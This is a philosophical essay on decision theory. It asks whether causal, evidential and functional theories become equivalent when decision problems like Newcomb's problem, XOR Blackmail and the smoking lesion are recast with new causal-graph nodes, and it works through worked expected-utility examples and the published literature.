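E[U | do(N = n)] = E[U | N = n] = E[U | A = f(n)]

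The following proof comes from no published source, although each step is standard. As in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), an intervention on N removes N's own factor. Since N has no parents, this factor is just P(n). Removing it from the joint probability leaves

P(n, a, y) / P(n) = P(a, y | n)

which is also what conditioning on N = n gives. Both operations therefore average U over the same distribution. And because f is one-to-one, N equals n in exactly the cases where A equals f(n). Conditioning on the act rules out the same cases as conditioning on the node, so the average stays the same.

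Under these assumptions, an evidential agent loses no information when she reasons back from the act to N, so a causal agent who starts at N gets the same figures.

If N has a parent, intervening on N cuts the arrow from that parent, whereas conditioning on N leaves it in place. This is why intervening on one twin's compiled program did nothing to the other's. The match can also fail if several values of N lead to the same act. Suppose there are two kinds of one-boxer, and the predictor fills the box for 99% of the resolute ones but only 1% of the sentimental ones. Choosing to be resolute has an expected value of $990,000. But an evidential agent who conditions on taking one box averages over both kinds. If fewer than one in 980 one-boxers are resolute, she takes two boxes.

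The result also holds in a case with three acts, from *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Death has predicted where the agent will be tomorrow and will look for her there. She can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo or climb Mount Olympus. Surviving in either city is worth $1,000 and dying there is worth nothing. Counting the climb, surviving on Olympus is worth −$1 and dying there is worth $500, because she gets to talk to the gods. Wherever Death is, Olympus is worse than both cities, so a causal agent won't go there. If Death never errs, intervening on the agent's algorithm and conditioning on where she goes both give $500 for Olympus and nothing for either city.

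The closest published result may be a theorem by Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. On Kment's theory, an agent should evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with every fact her decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws of nature. Suppose she is certain that these facts determine her act. One-boxing is then compatible with them only if she in fact takes one box, so the assumption amounts to conditioning on the act, and the theory gives the same figures as EDT. The unaffected facts determine her act as N does, but she doesn't intervene on them.

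### A copy of the act is always available

The result is less impressive than it looks, because a suitable N is so easy to invent. Let X be anything correlated with the act. Add a node N that is a copy of A, with arrows to A and X, and choose these probabilities:

P′(N = n) = P(A = n)

P′(x | N = n) = P(x | A = n)

Summing over N gives back the original probabilities for A and X, so data on acts and outcomes can't count against the new graph. Because N has no parents and A always takes the same value as N, intervening on N gives the same figures as EDT, including those that make EDT seem foolish.

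Pearl gives the example of a patient who avoids the doctor. Suppose that 30% of people who see a doctor are seriously ill, compared with 2% of those who don't. We can add a node for the tendency to see doctors and make it a cause of both the visits and the illness. Intervening on this node then raises the probability of illness from 2% to 30%, so the causal formula recommends staying at home.

Spohn gives a related reason for starting with a large graph and deleting variables from it. He says that adding variables to a smaller graph has no definite answer, because "the probabilities can be arbitrarily extended to the richer frame".

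The copy needn't even be an invention. Kment discusses a bet devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, for an agent who is certain that determinism is true. Proposition P says that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of nature, rules out her raising her arm now. By raising her arm or keeping it down, she accepts one of two bets on P:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
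| Keep arm down | $1 | −$10 |

Let the node N represent whether P is true. N depends only on yesterday and the laws, so it has no parents in her graph, and her act is a one-to-one function of it. If we intervene on N, keeping her arm down is worth $1 and raising it is worth −$1. If we intervene on her arm instead, raising it is $9 better than keeping it down, whatever the probability of P. Ahmed and Kment both think she should keep her arm down, which is what intervening on N recommends, but nobody would explain that advice by saying that she chooses yesterday's state of the universe.

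MacDermott and colleagues point out that EDT needs no causal information. We could watch similar agents face the same problem, record what they did and what they got, and estimate the payoff of each act. A graph built by copying the act contains only the information in these records, so we can't learn anything more by intervening on it.

A defender of the move can reply that the arrows out of N are causal claims, which may be false. A campaign that persuaded more people to have check-ups wouldn't make them ill, so the arrow from the tendency to the illness is wrong, however well it fits the records. But if Newcomb's problem is described so that the predictor studied the agent's disposition, the arrow to the prediction has a basis apart from the correlation.

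This is a good answer for physical nodes. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) presents timeless decision theory as this kind of construction, but the answer is harder to give there because no campaign can change the output of a computation.

### Acting against the disposition

Suppose that the prizes are closer together, with $1,000 in the transparent box and either $1,100 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent thinks she is equally likely to have either disposition, and the predictor reads it with 99% accuracy. But 10% of the time she acts against it, through a slip that the predictor can't foresee. If she intervenes on the disposition, she gets

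E[U | do(N = one)] = 0.99 × $1,100 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $1,189

E[U | do(N = two)] = 0.01 × $1,100 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $911

An evidential agent has to infer the disposition from the act, and the inference is right only 90% of the time. The probability that the opaque box is full is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892 if she takes one box and 0.108 if she takes two:

E[U | A = one] = 0.892 × $1,100 = $981.20

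E[U | A = two] = 0.108 × $1,100 + $1,000 = $1,118.80

So the moved decision favours one box and EDT favours two, because the slips affect the two calculations differently. They make the act weaker evidence, reducing the gap between the two probabilities from 0.98 to 0.784. They also lower the cost of a one-boxing disposition, because someone who has it will sometimes take the $1,000 by mistake. With these slips, the one-boxing disposition is better if the opaque prize is more than about $816, whereas the one-boxing act is better news only if the prize is more than about $1,276. If the prize is the usual million, both calculations favour one box, but they value one-boxing and two-boxing differently, at $990,100 and $10,900 under the intervention and at $892,000 and $109,000 under EDT.

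Moving the decision can still reproduce the rival theory when chance enters after the act. In another of Ahmed's cases, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* retells, Death can foresee whether the agent will stay in Damascus, flee to Aleppo or buy a coin for $1 and let the toss decide, but he can't foresee how the coin will land. If survival is worth $1,000, buying the coin is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499 and the other options are worth nothing. These values are the same whether she intervenes on her algorithm or conditions on her act, because the purchase always follows from the algorithm. An ordinary causal agent refuses the coin because she always values at least one city at $500 or more.

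A small amount of noise changes the moved decision's figures only slightly. With the usual prizes and an agent who slips once in 10,000 times, one-boxing is worth $990,000.10 and two-boxing $10,999.90. In Kment's theory, a small chance of the other act can change the values a lot. In his example, the agent is 99% confident in the prediction and thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. If she is certain that the past and the laws determine her act, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. If she is certain that they leave a 0.01% chance of the other act, the values are $500,000 and $501,000. As long as any chance remains, both acts are compatible with the unaffected facts, so assuming compatibility gives her no information about the box. Kment accepts the jump because he thinks it follows from a reasonable way of assessing options, but it is hard to believe that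 a difference she could hardly detect should change the values this much.

A defender of the move has a good reply to the case with the slips. The agent doesn't choose her slips, so if deliberation settles only N, then $1,189 and $911 are the values of her options. An evidential agent who also regards N as her option gets the same figures, since N still has no parents. Stern's rule of conditioning on the intention relies on the same idea. But the reply narrows the original claim, because the causal formula at N agrees with the evidential formula at N but not at A.

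Including the slips in the node ensures that the act again follows from it, but this does not repair the match, because the best value of the enlarged node is one that nobody can plan to bring about. The node now has four values, one for each disposition with and without a slip. The best is to be disposed to take one box and then take both by mistake, which is worth 0.99 × $1,100 + $1,000 = $2,089.

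### Nodes that the agent cannot choose

The smoking lesion raises the same difficulty without any noise. The proof applies to it perfectly, but nobody chooses whether to have a lesion.

Spohn's example of his lost glasses shows that a graph can represent a plan that the agent can't carry out. The best plan is to search the office if he left them there, the fridge if he put them there, and so on. He calls a plan like this, which makes acts depend on earlier variables, a dependency scheme. Suppose there are five equally likely places and each takes ten minutes to search. Following the scheme always takes ten minutes, while searching the places in a fixed order takes thirty minutes on average. We can draw an arrow from the location of the glasses to the search and calculate the scheme's expected utility, but Spohn can't follow the scheme because he doesn't know where the glasses are.

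He solves this by counting a scheme as feasible only if it makes each act depend solely on the decision node before it. The location of the glasses can then affect the search only through what the agent has seen and believes.

People have less control over the lesion than Spohn has over finding his glasses. Spohn could carry out any one of the searches and just doesn't know which is the right one, but someone with the lesion couldn't get rid of it even if a test revealed it.

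Causal theorists suspect that one-boxers also claim control they don't have. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, gives a case with two boxes, Lefty and Righty. Both contain $100 if an accurate predictor foresaw that the agent would take Lefty, and both contain $10 if he foresaw Righty. EDT values Lefty at $100 and Righty at $10, so an evidential agent would pay up to $90 extra for Lefty. Intervening on a disposition that the predictor has read gives the same values. CDT is indifferent between the boxes.

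Gallow thinks the appeal of Lefty is an illusion. As the agent leans towards Lefty, she becomes more confident that the boxes contain $100, but she controls only her confidence, not the money. A friend who could see into both boxes would think paying extra for Lefty was a waste, whatever he saw.

A defender can answer that the friend's test assumes what it is meant to prove. The friend looks into the boxes and treats their contents as fixed, which is right if the agent's choice is at A. If her choice is at N, he is looking at one of its effects. This reply shows only that the test is inconclusive, and the defender still has to explain why the agent controls N when she doesn't control a lesion.

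The best answer is to restrict the decision node to something the agent's deliberation settles. Spohn's decision qualifies, although the story may not give the agent one early enough to influence the prediction. The node for the agent's decision theory in Sjölander's graph also qualifies. Sjölander assumes that the gene in the smoking case has no arrow into this node. Even if it did, an intervention on the node would cut the arrow, and smoking would still come out ahead because adopting a theory doesn't change anyone's genes. But conditioning on the node in a graph with that arrow could favour refraining, because the gene would be the node's parent.

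*Cheating Death in Damascus* applies this answer to a case by James Joyce in which the agent has only partial control. She is deciding whether to shoot a despot. A fifth of the population have a lesion that strengthens their nerve but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of the rest, 10% shoot, and they always hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and not shooting 0. Shooting is evidence of the lesion, raising its probability from 0.2 to 0.16/0.24 = 2/3. Under EDT, shooting therefore has an expected value of about −16.7, and the agent should not shoot.

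For a functional decision theorist, the lesion can't change what a fixed mathematical function outputs for given inputs. It can only change whether the agent acts on that output. In one version of the case, an automatic tendency, which the lesion influences, determines the act with probability y. Otherwise she does what FDT recommends, and people in that position have the lesion only 20% of the time. The output "shoot" therefore adds

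(1 − y) × (0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10) = 2 × (1 − y)

to her expected utility, so FDT recommends shooting. The theory doesn't try to match EDT here, because most of the correlation comes from people whose deliberation made no difference.

That answer works less well if the lesion affects the inputs to the agent's decision function. The smoking lesion makes people love smoking, and an agent's desires are among those inputs. Intervening on the output for her actual desires still wouldn't change the lesion, but she may be unsure which desires she has, and so which output is hers. *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives this uncertainty as one reason to prefer XOR Blackmail to the smoking lesion as a case against EDT.

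### Receiving the blackmailer's letter

An observation can remove the link between an act and an outcome, as when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, or create one, as in XOR Blackmail.

The honest predictor sends his letter if and only if the agent will pay the $1,000 and the house has no termites, or she won't pay and it has them. Suppose that termites have a probability of 1% and cost $1,000,000, and that he never errs. The letter is a common effect of the agent's policy and the termites:

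```
  policy  Π ----> letter <---- T   termites
```

Before the letter arrives, her policy is not evidence about whether there are termites. Once she has the letter, her policy is evidence about them. An evidential agent then pays, because she expects to lose $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing.

If she chooses a policy and sets the letter aside, she gets different figures:

| Policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Expected cost |
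|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | letter arrives, costs $1,000 | no letter, costs $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | no letter, costs nothing | letter arrives, costs $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

Refusing is better by $990, the expected cost of a 99% chance of having to pay $1,000. The formula in *Cheating Death in Damascus* includes the $1,000 even when no letter comes, which puts the expected cost of paying at $11,000, but refusing is still better.

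The mismatch arises because one agent uses the letter and the other doesn't. A causal agent who chooses a policy but still uses the letter in her calculation also pays. An evidential agent who compares policies before any letter arrives expects to lose $10,990 from a policy of paying and $10,000 from a policy of refusing, so she prefers to refuse. The proof therefore extends to cases with observations, provided that both calculations use the observation or neither does.

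Gallow discusses a gentler case of the same kind. Santa has left one gift for the agent and one for her sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. The agent has a decorative sticker to put on either gift, and an oracle with news from the future tells her that the gift she puts it on contains the toy. If she trusts the oracle completely, conditioning on this news makes her certain of getting the toy if she puts the sticker on her own gift. If she sets the news aside, her chance of getting the toy is one half wherever she puts the sticker. Gallow credits cases with this structure to Roberts, who argues that it is rational for her to put the sticker on her own gift and concludes that doing so would cause Santa to have put the toy there. Gallow rejects the causal conclusion.

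In XOR Blackmail, a defender of the moved decision can welcome its departure from EDT. Among 10,000 houses, 100 have termites whether or not their owners would pay. If all the owners would pay, the predictor collects $9.9 million, and the 100 houses still have termites. An evidential theorist can object that the agent has received a letter, and that among people with letters, the ones who pay lose far less. That is true, but it compares the owners of 9,900 sound houses with the owners of 100 infested ones. Paying changes which group gets the letters and doesn't protect any house.

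The defender still has to explain when an agent may set evidence aside. The rule that saves the agent $990 here also requires her to give the wealthy psychologist $5 after the coin has landed tails, and the second verdict isn't automatically appealing because the first one is.

### Nodes that are part of the act

An arrow from N to A also presupposes that N and A are distinct. Pearl's surgery applies only if it makes sense to change the act without changing the node upstream of it.

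Kment imposes a similar requirement. A fact counts as unaffected by a decision only if it is distinct from each of the options, and he suggests that distinct facts may need to be more than non-identical. Raising one's left arm is part of raising both arms, though the two are not identical. If we drew an arrow from the first to the second, an intervention on the second could describe someone who raises both arms while her left arm stays down.

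A policy might be too close to the act in the same way. If having a policy of taking one box just means taking one box when the occasion comes, then no agent can have the policy and take two boxes. Choosing the policy would just be choosing the act under another description, so it couldn't influence a prediction that the act can't influence.

The problem shows up in how *Cheating Death in Damascus* treats Egan's button, which kills all psychopaths. Its graph has an arrow from the output of the agent's algorithm to whether she is a psychopath, on the grounds that psychopathy consists in a tendency to do things like pressing the button. On this graph, pressing would make her a psychopath, so she refrains. But the paper grants that people are born psychopaths or not and that no act can change this, so the arrow represents what psychopathy consists of, not what causes it. An alternative graph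 treats psychopathy like the shooter's lesion, as something that partly bypasses her reasoning. The output then has no effect on whether she is a psychopath, and she may do better to press.

Defenders can avoid the problem by picking nodes that the act could fail to follow. Barnett's source code is a physical thing, and someone could push the robot's arm after the code has run. Spohn's decision to drink the toxin comes hours before noon, and someone could smash the glass in the meantime. These possibilities are compatible with the equality result, which requires only that the agent give no probability to the act's departing from the node. The node and the act are distinct if something could cause a departure, even if she is sure that nothing will.

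Logical nodes are distinct from physical acts in the same sense, since a calculator with a broken screen can display the wrong sum. But they may not be distinct from each other. Suppose one program outputs the opposite of whatever another outputs. If each output has its own parentless node, intervening on one leaves the other unchanged, which contradicts the description of the programs. The defender can derive both outputs from a single node, but she has to know about the connection before drawing the graph.

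For the psychopath button, she might accept that the arrow isn't causal but argue that it still matters. Kment's account gives her some support. On that account, a decision affects a fact if it is part of what makes the fact true, and an agent shouldn't hold such a fact fixed when comparing options. Whether this helps depends on the trait. Today's decision may be part of what constitutes someone's reputation for honesty at the end of her life, but a choice made at forty can hardly be part of what constitutes a condition she has had since birth.

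## Whether the recastings show the theories to be equivalent

In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent who chooses at N and an evidential agent who chooses at A calculate the same two expected utilities. Some people conclude from results like this that the theories were never different. Others reply that anyone allowed to redraw the problem can make any theory look like any other. The two sides usually mean different kinds of equivalence.

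### Three things equivalence could mean

The weakest claim of equivalence is that for every problem there is some graph on which one theory's formula gives the other theory's recommendation. I'll call this free-graph agreement. A stronger claim, fixed-graph agreement, is that the theories recommend the same option even when facts outside both theories determine the graph and what the agent is choosing. The strongest claim is that the theories have shared reasons, meaning that the same considerations count for and against an option in both theories, with the same weight.

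Theories that share reasons would also agree on a fixed graph, and theories that agree on a fixed graph agree on some graph, but the reverse doesn't follow. Two doctors may both prescribe rest for a patient, one because she suspects an infection and the other because she thinks the patient is overworked. They will probably disagree about the next patient.

On its own, a recasting shows only free-graph agreement. Pearl's extra node F lets EDT reproduce CDT, and a copy of the act lets CDT reproduce EDT. Because a copy of the act is always available, this kind of agreement is easy to get. To get fixed-graph agreement from a recasting, we would need independent reasons to think that the new node exists, that its arrows are correct, and that the agent chooses at that node.

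It is harder to show that the two theories recommend an act for the same reasons. The evidential agent takes one box because doing so is good news about the million. Spohn's agent takes one box because her decision causes the predictor to supply the million. Suppose they both learn that the predictor looked only at a gene that also influences people's decisions. Taking one box is still good news, so the evidential agent still takes one box, but Spohn's agent now takes both. The reasons that led them to the same choice in the original problem can therefore lead them to different choices in another.

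### Six theories and three problems

MacDermott and colleagues sort decision theories by whether the agent conditions or intervenes, which arrows she counts, which node she varies, and whether she takes account of what she has seen. They call a theory "updateful" if she does take account of it. This gives six theories, which they compare on the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the version with transparent boxes, and the twin prisoner's dilemma:

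| Theory | Operation | Node | Observations | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | condition | A | used | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | intervene, physical arrows | A | used | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | intervene, logical arrows | A | used | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | condition | Π | ignored | one box | one box | cooperate |
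| Updateless CDT | intervene, physical arrows | Π | ignored | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | intervene, logical arrows | Π | ignored | one box | one box | cooperate |

(At one point their text has CDT taking one box when the boxes are transparent, but their table and the rest of their argument have it taking two.)

These differences in advice don't all come from different pictures of the world. In the physical graph of the twins, suppose the agent thinks the shared source code S is as likely to be code that cooperates as code that defects. With the payoffs used earlier, her options are worth:

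| Operation on the same graph | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| condition on her act A₁ | 2 | 1 |
| intervene on A₁ | 1 | 2 |
| condition on her program Π₁ | 2 | 1 |
| intervene on Π₁ | 1 | 2 |

The arrows and probabilities are the same in every row, so EDT and CDT don't have fixed-graph agreement here. The causal agent would also get 2 and 1 by intervening on S, and a defender of equivalence can point this out. But "intervene on A₁" and "intervene on S" are different instructions for using the same graph, and CDT as most people understand it includes only the first.

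The logical theories do need another graph. MacDermott and colleagues suggest reversing the arrow from the policy to the act to get updateful FDT. Their intuition is that choosing an act logically affects one's decision rule. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is then worth $990,000, as it was when we reversed the arrow between N and A. When the boxes are transparent, the reversed arrow would complete a loop from the act to the policy, to the prediction, and back to the act, so the suggestion needs more work before it defines a theory.

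In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the agent has no relevant observation to ignore, so CDT and updateless CDT must differ only because the decision node moves from A to Π. MacDermott and colleagues remark that this move rarely matters by itself. That is plausible for evidential theories, but this problem is an exception for causal ones.

The six theories show only four patterns of advice. EDT and updateful FDT agree on all three problems, as do updateless EDT and FDT. The first pair agree only because of which problems were selected, since MacDermott and colleagues expect them to disagree about XOR Blackmail. They think updateless EDT and FDT differ only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion, and that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. This pair comes closest in the table to practical equivalence, but the equivalence is in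 their advice and not their reasons. An agent who cooperates because her policy is evidence about her twin's has a different reason from one who thinks she settles what both of them do.

Sometimes two labels do seem to refer to the same theory. An earlier scheme by Scott Garrabrant had eight positions because it also classified theories by whether the agent thinks of herself as a physical thing or as an algorithm. MacDermott and colleagues drop this distinction for evidential theories, because evidence about what the agent decides here is also evidence about what similar agents decide in similar situations, and vice versa. The two descriptions then lead to the same calculation on any graph, which is much more than a recasting provides.

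### The case for equivalence

The best general argument for equivalence is that EDT can emulate CDT. An evidential agent whose network includes Pearl's node F can calculate whatever a causal agent can.

But to fill in the probabilities for F, we need to know what would happen if something outside the usual causes set the act. Records of what people do and what they get aren't enough, because they mix the effects of the act with the effects of its causes. The recasting therefore needs the causal information that EDT was supposed to do without. Similarly, writing an interpreter for one programming language in another shows that the second can express every program in the first, but a programmer might still have good reasons to prefer one of them. A causal theorist can even take the recasting as support, since the evidential agent got the right answer by rebuilding a causal model.

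A more ambitious argument holds that all the theories converge once the agent's model is good enough. Abram Demski developed a version of it in a series of posts called *CDT=EDT?*, which claims that the two are the same theory in the cases that should matter most. The argument has a version for Bayes nets, which are graphs like the ones used here. Observations influence the agent's epistemic state E, which is everything she believes, and E alone determines the probabilities of her acts. She knows that E = e. Then for any outcome y and any act a that she gives some positive probability,

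P(y | A = a, E = e) = P(y | do(A = a), E = e)

The reason is the same as in Eells's tickle defence, except that E takes the place of the agent's motives. This is fixed-graph agreement, and it holds for every graph of that form.

Demski later withdrew support for this line of argument. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, he writes that he had insisted on careful representation without noticing that he was insisting on Bayes nets. He changed his mind because of a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor. An agent who sees that the large box is full can infer that she will take only that box. Taking both then has probability zero, so the equation above does not apply to it. She might try to keep every act possible by refusing to do anything she is nearly certain she will do. But that rule would then force her to take both boxes, regardless of the money.

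Demski found it more natural to let the agent suspect that she is inside the predictor's simulation, as in the copy-based defence of causal one-boxing. In that setting, a causal agent who is a thirder and an evidential agent who is a halfer can both follow the policy that an updateless agent would choose. The post's title is a slogan for this result, but he added a correction after the researcher Wei Dai pointed out that the three agents don't coordinate equally well. A comment on the post describes a driver who can't tell two junctions apart. She gets 1 if she exits at the first, 0 if she exits at the second, and 2 if she drives through both. Driving on is the best policy, but if she expects always to exit, she is certain that she is at the first junction. She then expects that if she drives on, she will exit at the second and get nothing. So a causal agent has no reason to change her policy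 of exiting, which is worth 1, even though driving on at both junctions is worth 2.

Which theories agree therefore depends on the representation. Bayes nets with a known epistemic state make CDT and EDT agree, and Demski's later setting brings updateless choice close to both. Demski shows why experience may not select the right representation, even though an agent whose expectations keep failing should eventually revise them. With a perfect predictor, a learner never sees a full box in a round where she takes both. She can go on believing anything about how doing so would turn out, and her initial assumptions determine whether she takes one box or two. He suggests that she could work out what she would do on seeing a full box and then observe what happens to agents who would do that, but he hasn't found an algorithm that uses this information.

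The convergence argument also needs a standard for when a model is good enough. If a good model is one that leads to the right advice, the theories will agree by definition, and we can't pick the model without already knowing the right advice.

*Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) argues that causal and evidential theories, properly qualified, agree in a narrower class of cases. It claims that problems with a common cause, such as a gene that influences choices, are equivalent to ones where the predictor makes her prediction come true by interfering with the agent's decision. The theories then disagree only where the predictor predicts the decision without interfering with it. An arrow from N to A could represent either a gene that interferes with a decision or a disposition expressed in one, so anyone who accepts this argument needs more than the graph to know which problem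 she is in.

### What the agent controls

If moving the decision to N makes the causal formula advise one-boxing, a two-boxer will deny that the agent decides at N. On this view, recasting only turns the dispute into one about what the agent controls. I think this is right about causal theorists, functional theorists and Spohn, who agree that the agent should choose whatever has the best effects but disagree about whether she controls an act, a decision, a policy or the output of an algorithm.

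The relocation is useful because parts of the new question have answers. We can ask whether the predictor read the agent's source code or her genes, and whether she made up her mind before or after he made his prediction. If Spohn's agent first thinks about the boxes after the prediction and had no earlier commitment, that counts against NP2*, whatever one thinks of rationality.

But it describes the older dispute poorly. An evidential theorist needn't claim that the agent controls the prediction, or anything else besides her act. He can agree with the causal theorist that her choice doesn't change what is in the box, and still tell her to choose the act that would be the best news.

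Whether Spohn changed CDT or applied it depends on how we define the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes CDT as a theory about an act's consequences. Lewis's version considers only acts the agent can perform now. If Lewis's agent accepts Spohn's graph of Newcomb's problem, with a decision T that lies in her past, the contents of the box don't depend on anything she can do now. She therefore takes both boxes, while Spohn's agent takes one. The two agents accept the same causal facts but choose differently, so Spohn has changed the theory as Lewis defined it.

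The toxin puzzle gives a more mixed result. Suppose forming an intention is an act the agent can perform this evening. That act would then affect the scanner's reading, so Lewis could agree that she should form the intention to drink if she can. Up to midnight, Spohn is applying ordinary causal reasoning to a mental act that others had overlooked. At noon the next day the two theories disagree, because Lewis's agent compares drinking with not drinking and doesn't drink, while Spohn's agent carries out her decision to drink.

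A wider definition might include Spohn. According to the encyclopedia, Brian Hedden has proposed renaming the theory "counterfactual decision theory", since its guiding idea is to promote options that would have good outcomes if the agent realised them. That idea doesn't require an option to be a bodily act. But it leaves open which options the agent has when she is standing at the boxes, which is what Spohn and the two-boxers disagree about.

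### One formula and two kinds of supposition

Joyce showed in 1999 how much CDT and EDT have in common. Both fit the formula

V(a) = Σ P(w ‖ a) × u(w)

The sum runs over possible outcomes w, and P(w ‖ a) is the probability of w on the supposition that the agent does a. The formula gives EDT if she supposes a by conditioning on it, and CDT if she supposes it causally, for instance by intervening. Joyce also proved a representation theorem, which derives probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences if they meet certain conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem yields EDT or CDT depending on how we interpret the probability in the formula.

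A standard example from the philosophy of language illustrates the two kinds of supposition. If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, then someone else did, because we know that Kennedy was shot. If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, then Kennedy would probably have survived the day. Two people who agree about what happened in Dallas can therefore give different answers when asked to suppose that Oswald wasn't the shooter, because one may revise her beliefs about who fired while the other imagines history going differently.

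An evidential and a causal agent can share an entire causal model. In the smoking lesion problem, both know that smoking is harmless and that the lesion causes cancer. But they use different probabilities for cancer when they compare smoking with refraining, because they suppose the acts in different ways. Writing both theories with a common formula preserves this difference and makes it clear exactly where it lies, much as writing two circles with the same equation makes it clear that they differ only in radius.

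The kind of supposition also affects how a theory behaves in problems other than the one that prompted the recasting. The encyclopedia cites a 2024 result by Nielsen that only CDT respects the value of information, roughly the principle that an agent should never pay to avoid learning something before she chooses. EDT can violate this principle in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can look into the opaque box for free before she chooses, and the predictor forecasts her actual choice with 99% accuracy.

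An evidential agent knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees. Looking is therefore as bad news as two-boxing and is worth only $11,000, whereas taking one box without looking is worth $990,000. She would pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking. An ordinary causal agent takes both boxes either way and doesn't mind looking. An agent who chooses a disposition to take one box whatever she sees expects $990,000 whether or not she looks, so she wouldn't pay to avoid it either. In the original problem, this agent's expected values matched EDT's exactly. But she and the evidential agent value a free look differently, which is hard to explain if the recasting had shown that they follow the same theory.

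### Assigning acts and assigning rules

We can also compare the theories by the experiment that would supply the numbers each one needs. MacDermott and colleagues give a procedure for several of them. An evidential agent needs only records of similar players. A causal agent needs a trial that assigns acts at random, in a way the predictor can't foresee. For updateless CDT, the experimenters randomly assign decision rules instead of acts, and they do so before the predictor studies the players. The players then follow their rules when they reach the boxes.

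If half the players are disposed to take one box, the expected results with the usual sums are:

| Procedure | Ordinary: one box | Ordinary: two boxes | Transparent: one box | Transparent: two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record what players choose | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Assign acts after the prediction | $500,000 | $501,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Assign rules before the prediction | $990,000 | $11,000 | $990,010 | $11,000 |

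With transparent boxes, the top two rows include only players who see that the second box is full. The bottom row includes everyone who follows the rule, and players following its "one box" rule take both boxes if the second is empty.

Recording choices and assigning rules give the same figures in the ordinary problem, as we would expect from the recasting, but different figures when the players can see the money. Assigning acts gives different figures from assigning rules in both problems. These procedures therefore measure different quantities, and E[U | do(A)] and E[U | do(Π)] differ in more than notation.

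The experiments can't settle which quantity should guide a choice, because evidential, causal and updateless theorists can all accept every number in the table. Someone who trains players before the prediction should use the bottom row, because she is assigning rules. A player who is already at the boxes may say that she is choosing an act, not a rule, and that the middle row describes her situation. A theorist who thinks she should still use the bottom row must give her a reason other than the results of trials.

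FDT has no row of its own because no one can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would find out what follows from an intervention on a logical variable. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's epistemic problem. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, experimenters could assign a rule to one player, but that would test do(Π₁), which leaves her twin's rule unchanged. They could rewrite the source code that both programs come from, which would test do(S). If the twins' code has separate origins, the experimenters could give both players the same rule, but they would then have produced the match themselves, and the result wouldn't show that either player's choice determines what the other does.

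### Rewriting moral theories as consequentialist

Moral philosophers have had a similar debate. According to consequentialism, people should bring about the best available outcome, and many moral theories seem to conflict with it. On one such theory, it is wrong to break a promise even when doing so would stop two other people from breaking theirs. If each broken promise has a value of −1, a consequentialist should break hers, since −1 is better than −2. But if we give her own breach a value of −3 in her ranking, keeping the promise leads to the better outcome (−2 rather than −3), and breaking it is wrong on the consequentialist theory too.

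James Dreier argued in the early 1990s that very many moral theories can be rewritten as forms of consequentialism if the ranking of outcomes may differ from one agent to another. He concluded that the label "consequentialist" doesn't mark the most important division between moral theories. Douglas Portmore has defended this kind of rewriting, but he holds that two theories can agree about which acts are right and still differ about what makes them right. Campbell Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011) replies to the general claim by arguing that some moral theories can't be rewritten this way if consequentialism has to use one ranking for everybody and meet two further conditions.

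The three kinds of equivalence in decision theory correspond fairly closely to positions in this debate. Dreier's method resembles free-graph agreement, because the formula stays the same while the person applying it adjusts its inputs. Brown's restriction works like fixing the graph, since it removes the freedom that made universal agreement possible. Portmore's point about explanation concerns shared reasons. In the promise example, one person keeps her word because she gave it, and another because her own breach would make the outcome worse by her ranking.

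Recasting a decision theory is in one respect more constrained than rewriting a moral theory. No experiment can show that −3 is the wrong value for a broken promise, but an experiment can show that an arrow out of a physical node is false, as in Pearl's example of the patient who avoids the doctor. This constraint is much weaker for logical nodes, so recasting with them is more like rewriting a moral ranking.

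### Commitment to one's past self

Elias Schmied's recent *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that CDT and EDT are about which choices are rational, while FDT and similar theories belong to "commitment theory", which is about how people should bind their future selves to choose otherwise. On this view, the two groups of theories don't compete. Everyone agrees that committing oneself in advance can help, so Schmied argues that a person should commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Schmied claims that she will then act in accordance with FDT without having to believe in any strange influence over the past.

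The proposal's main test is a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. In Schmied's version, an agent must take one of two boxes. Taking the right-hand box will cover her living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has put a bomb in the left-hand box if and only if he predicted that she would take the right-hand one on seeing the bomb. She sees the bomb, and she will burn to death if she takes the left-hand box.

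A policy of taking the left-hand box even on seeing a bomb carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of death and otherwise saves her the cleaning. Taking the right-hand box as a policy makes the cleaning almost certain. So unless she thinks burning to death is more than 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning, the best policy in advance is the one that now kills her. Schmied's version of the agent takes the left-hand box out of loyalty to her past self. This makes her choice easier to imagine, but it doesn't show whether she should have made it. One reader said he would pay a few hundred dollars to honour an earlier commitment, but would not burn to death for one.

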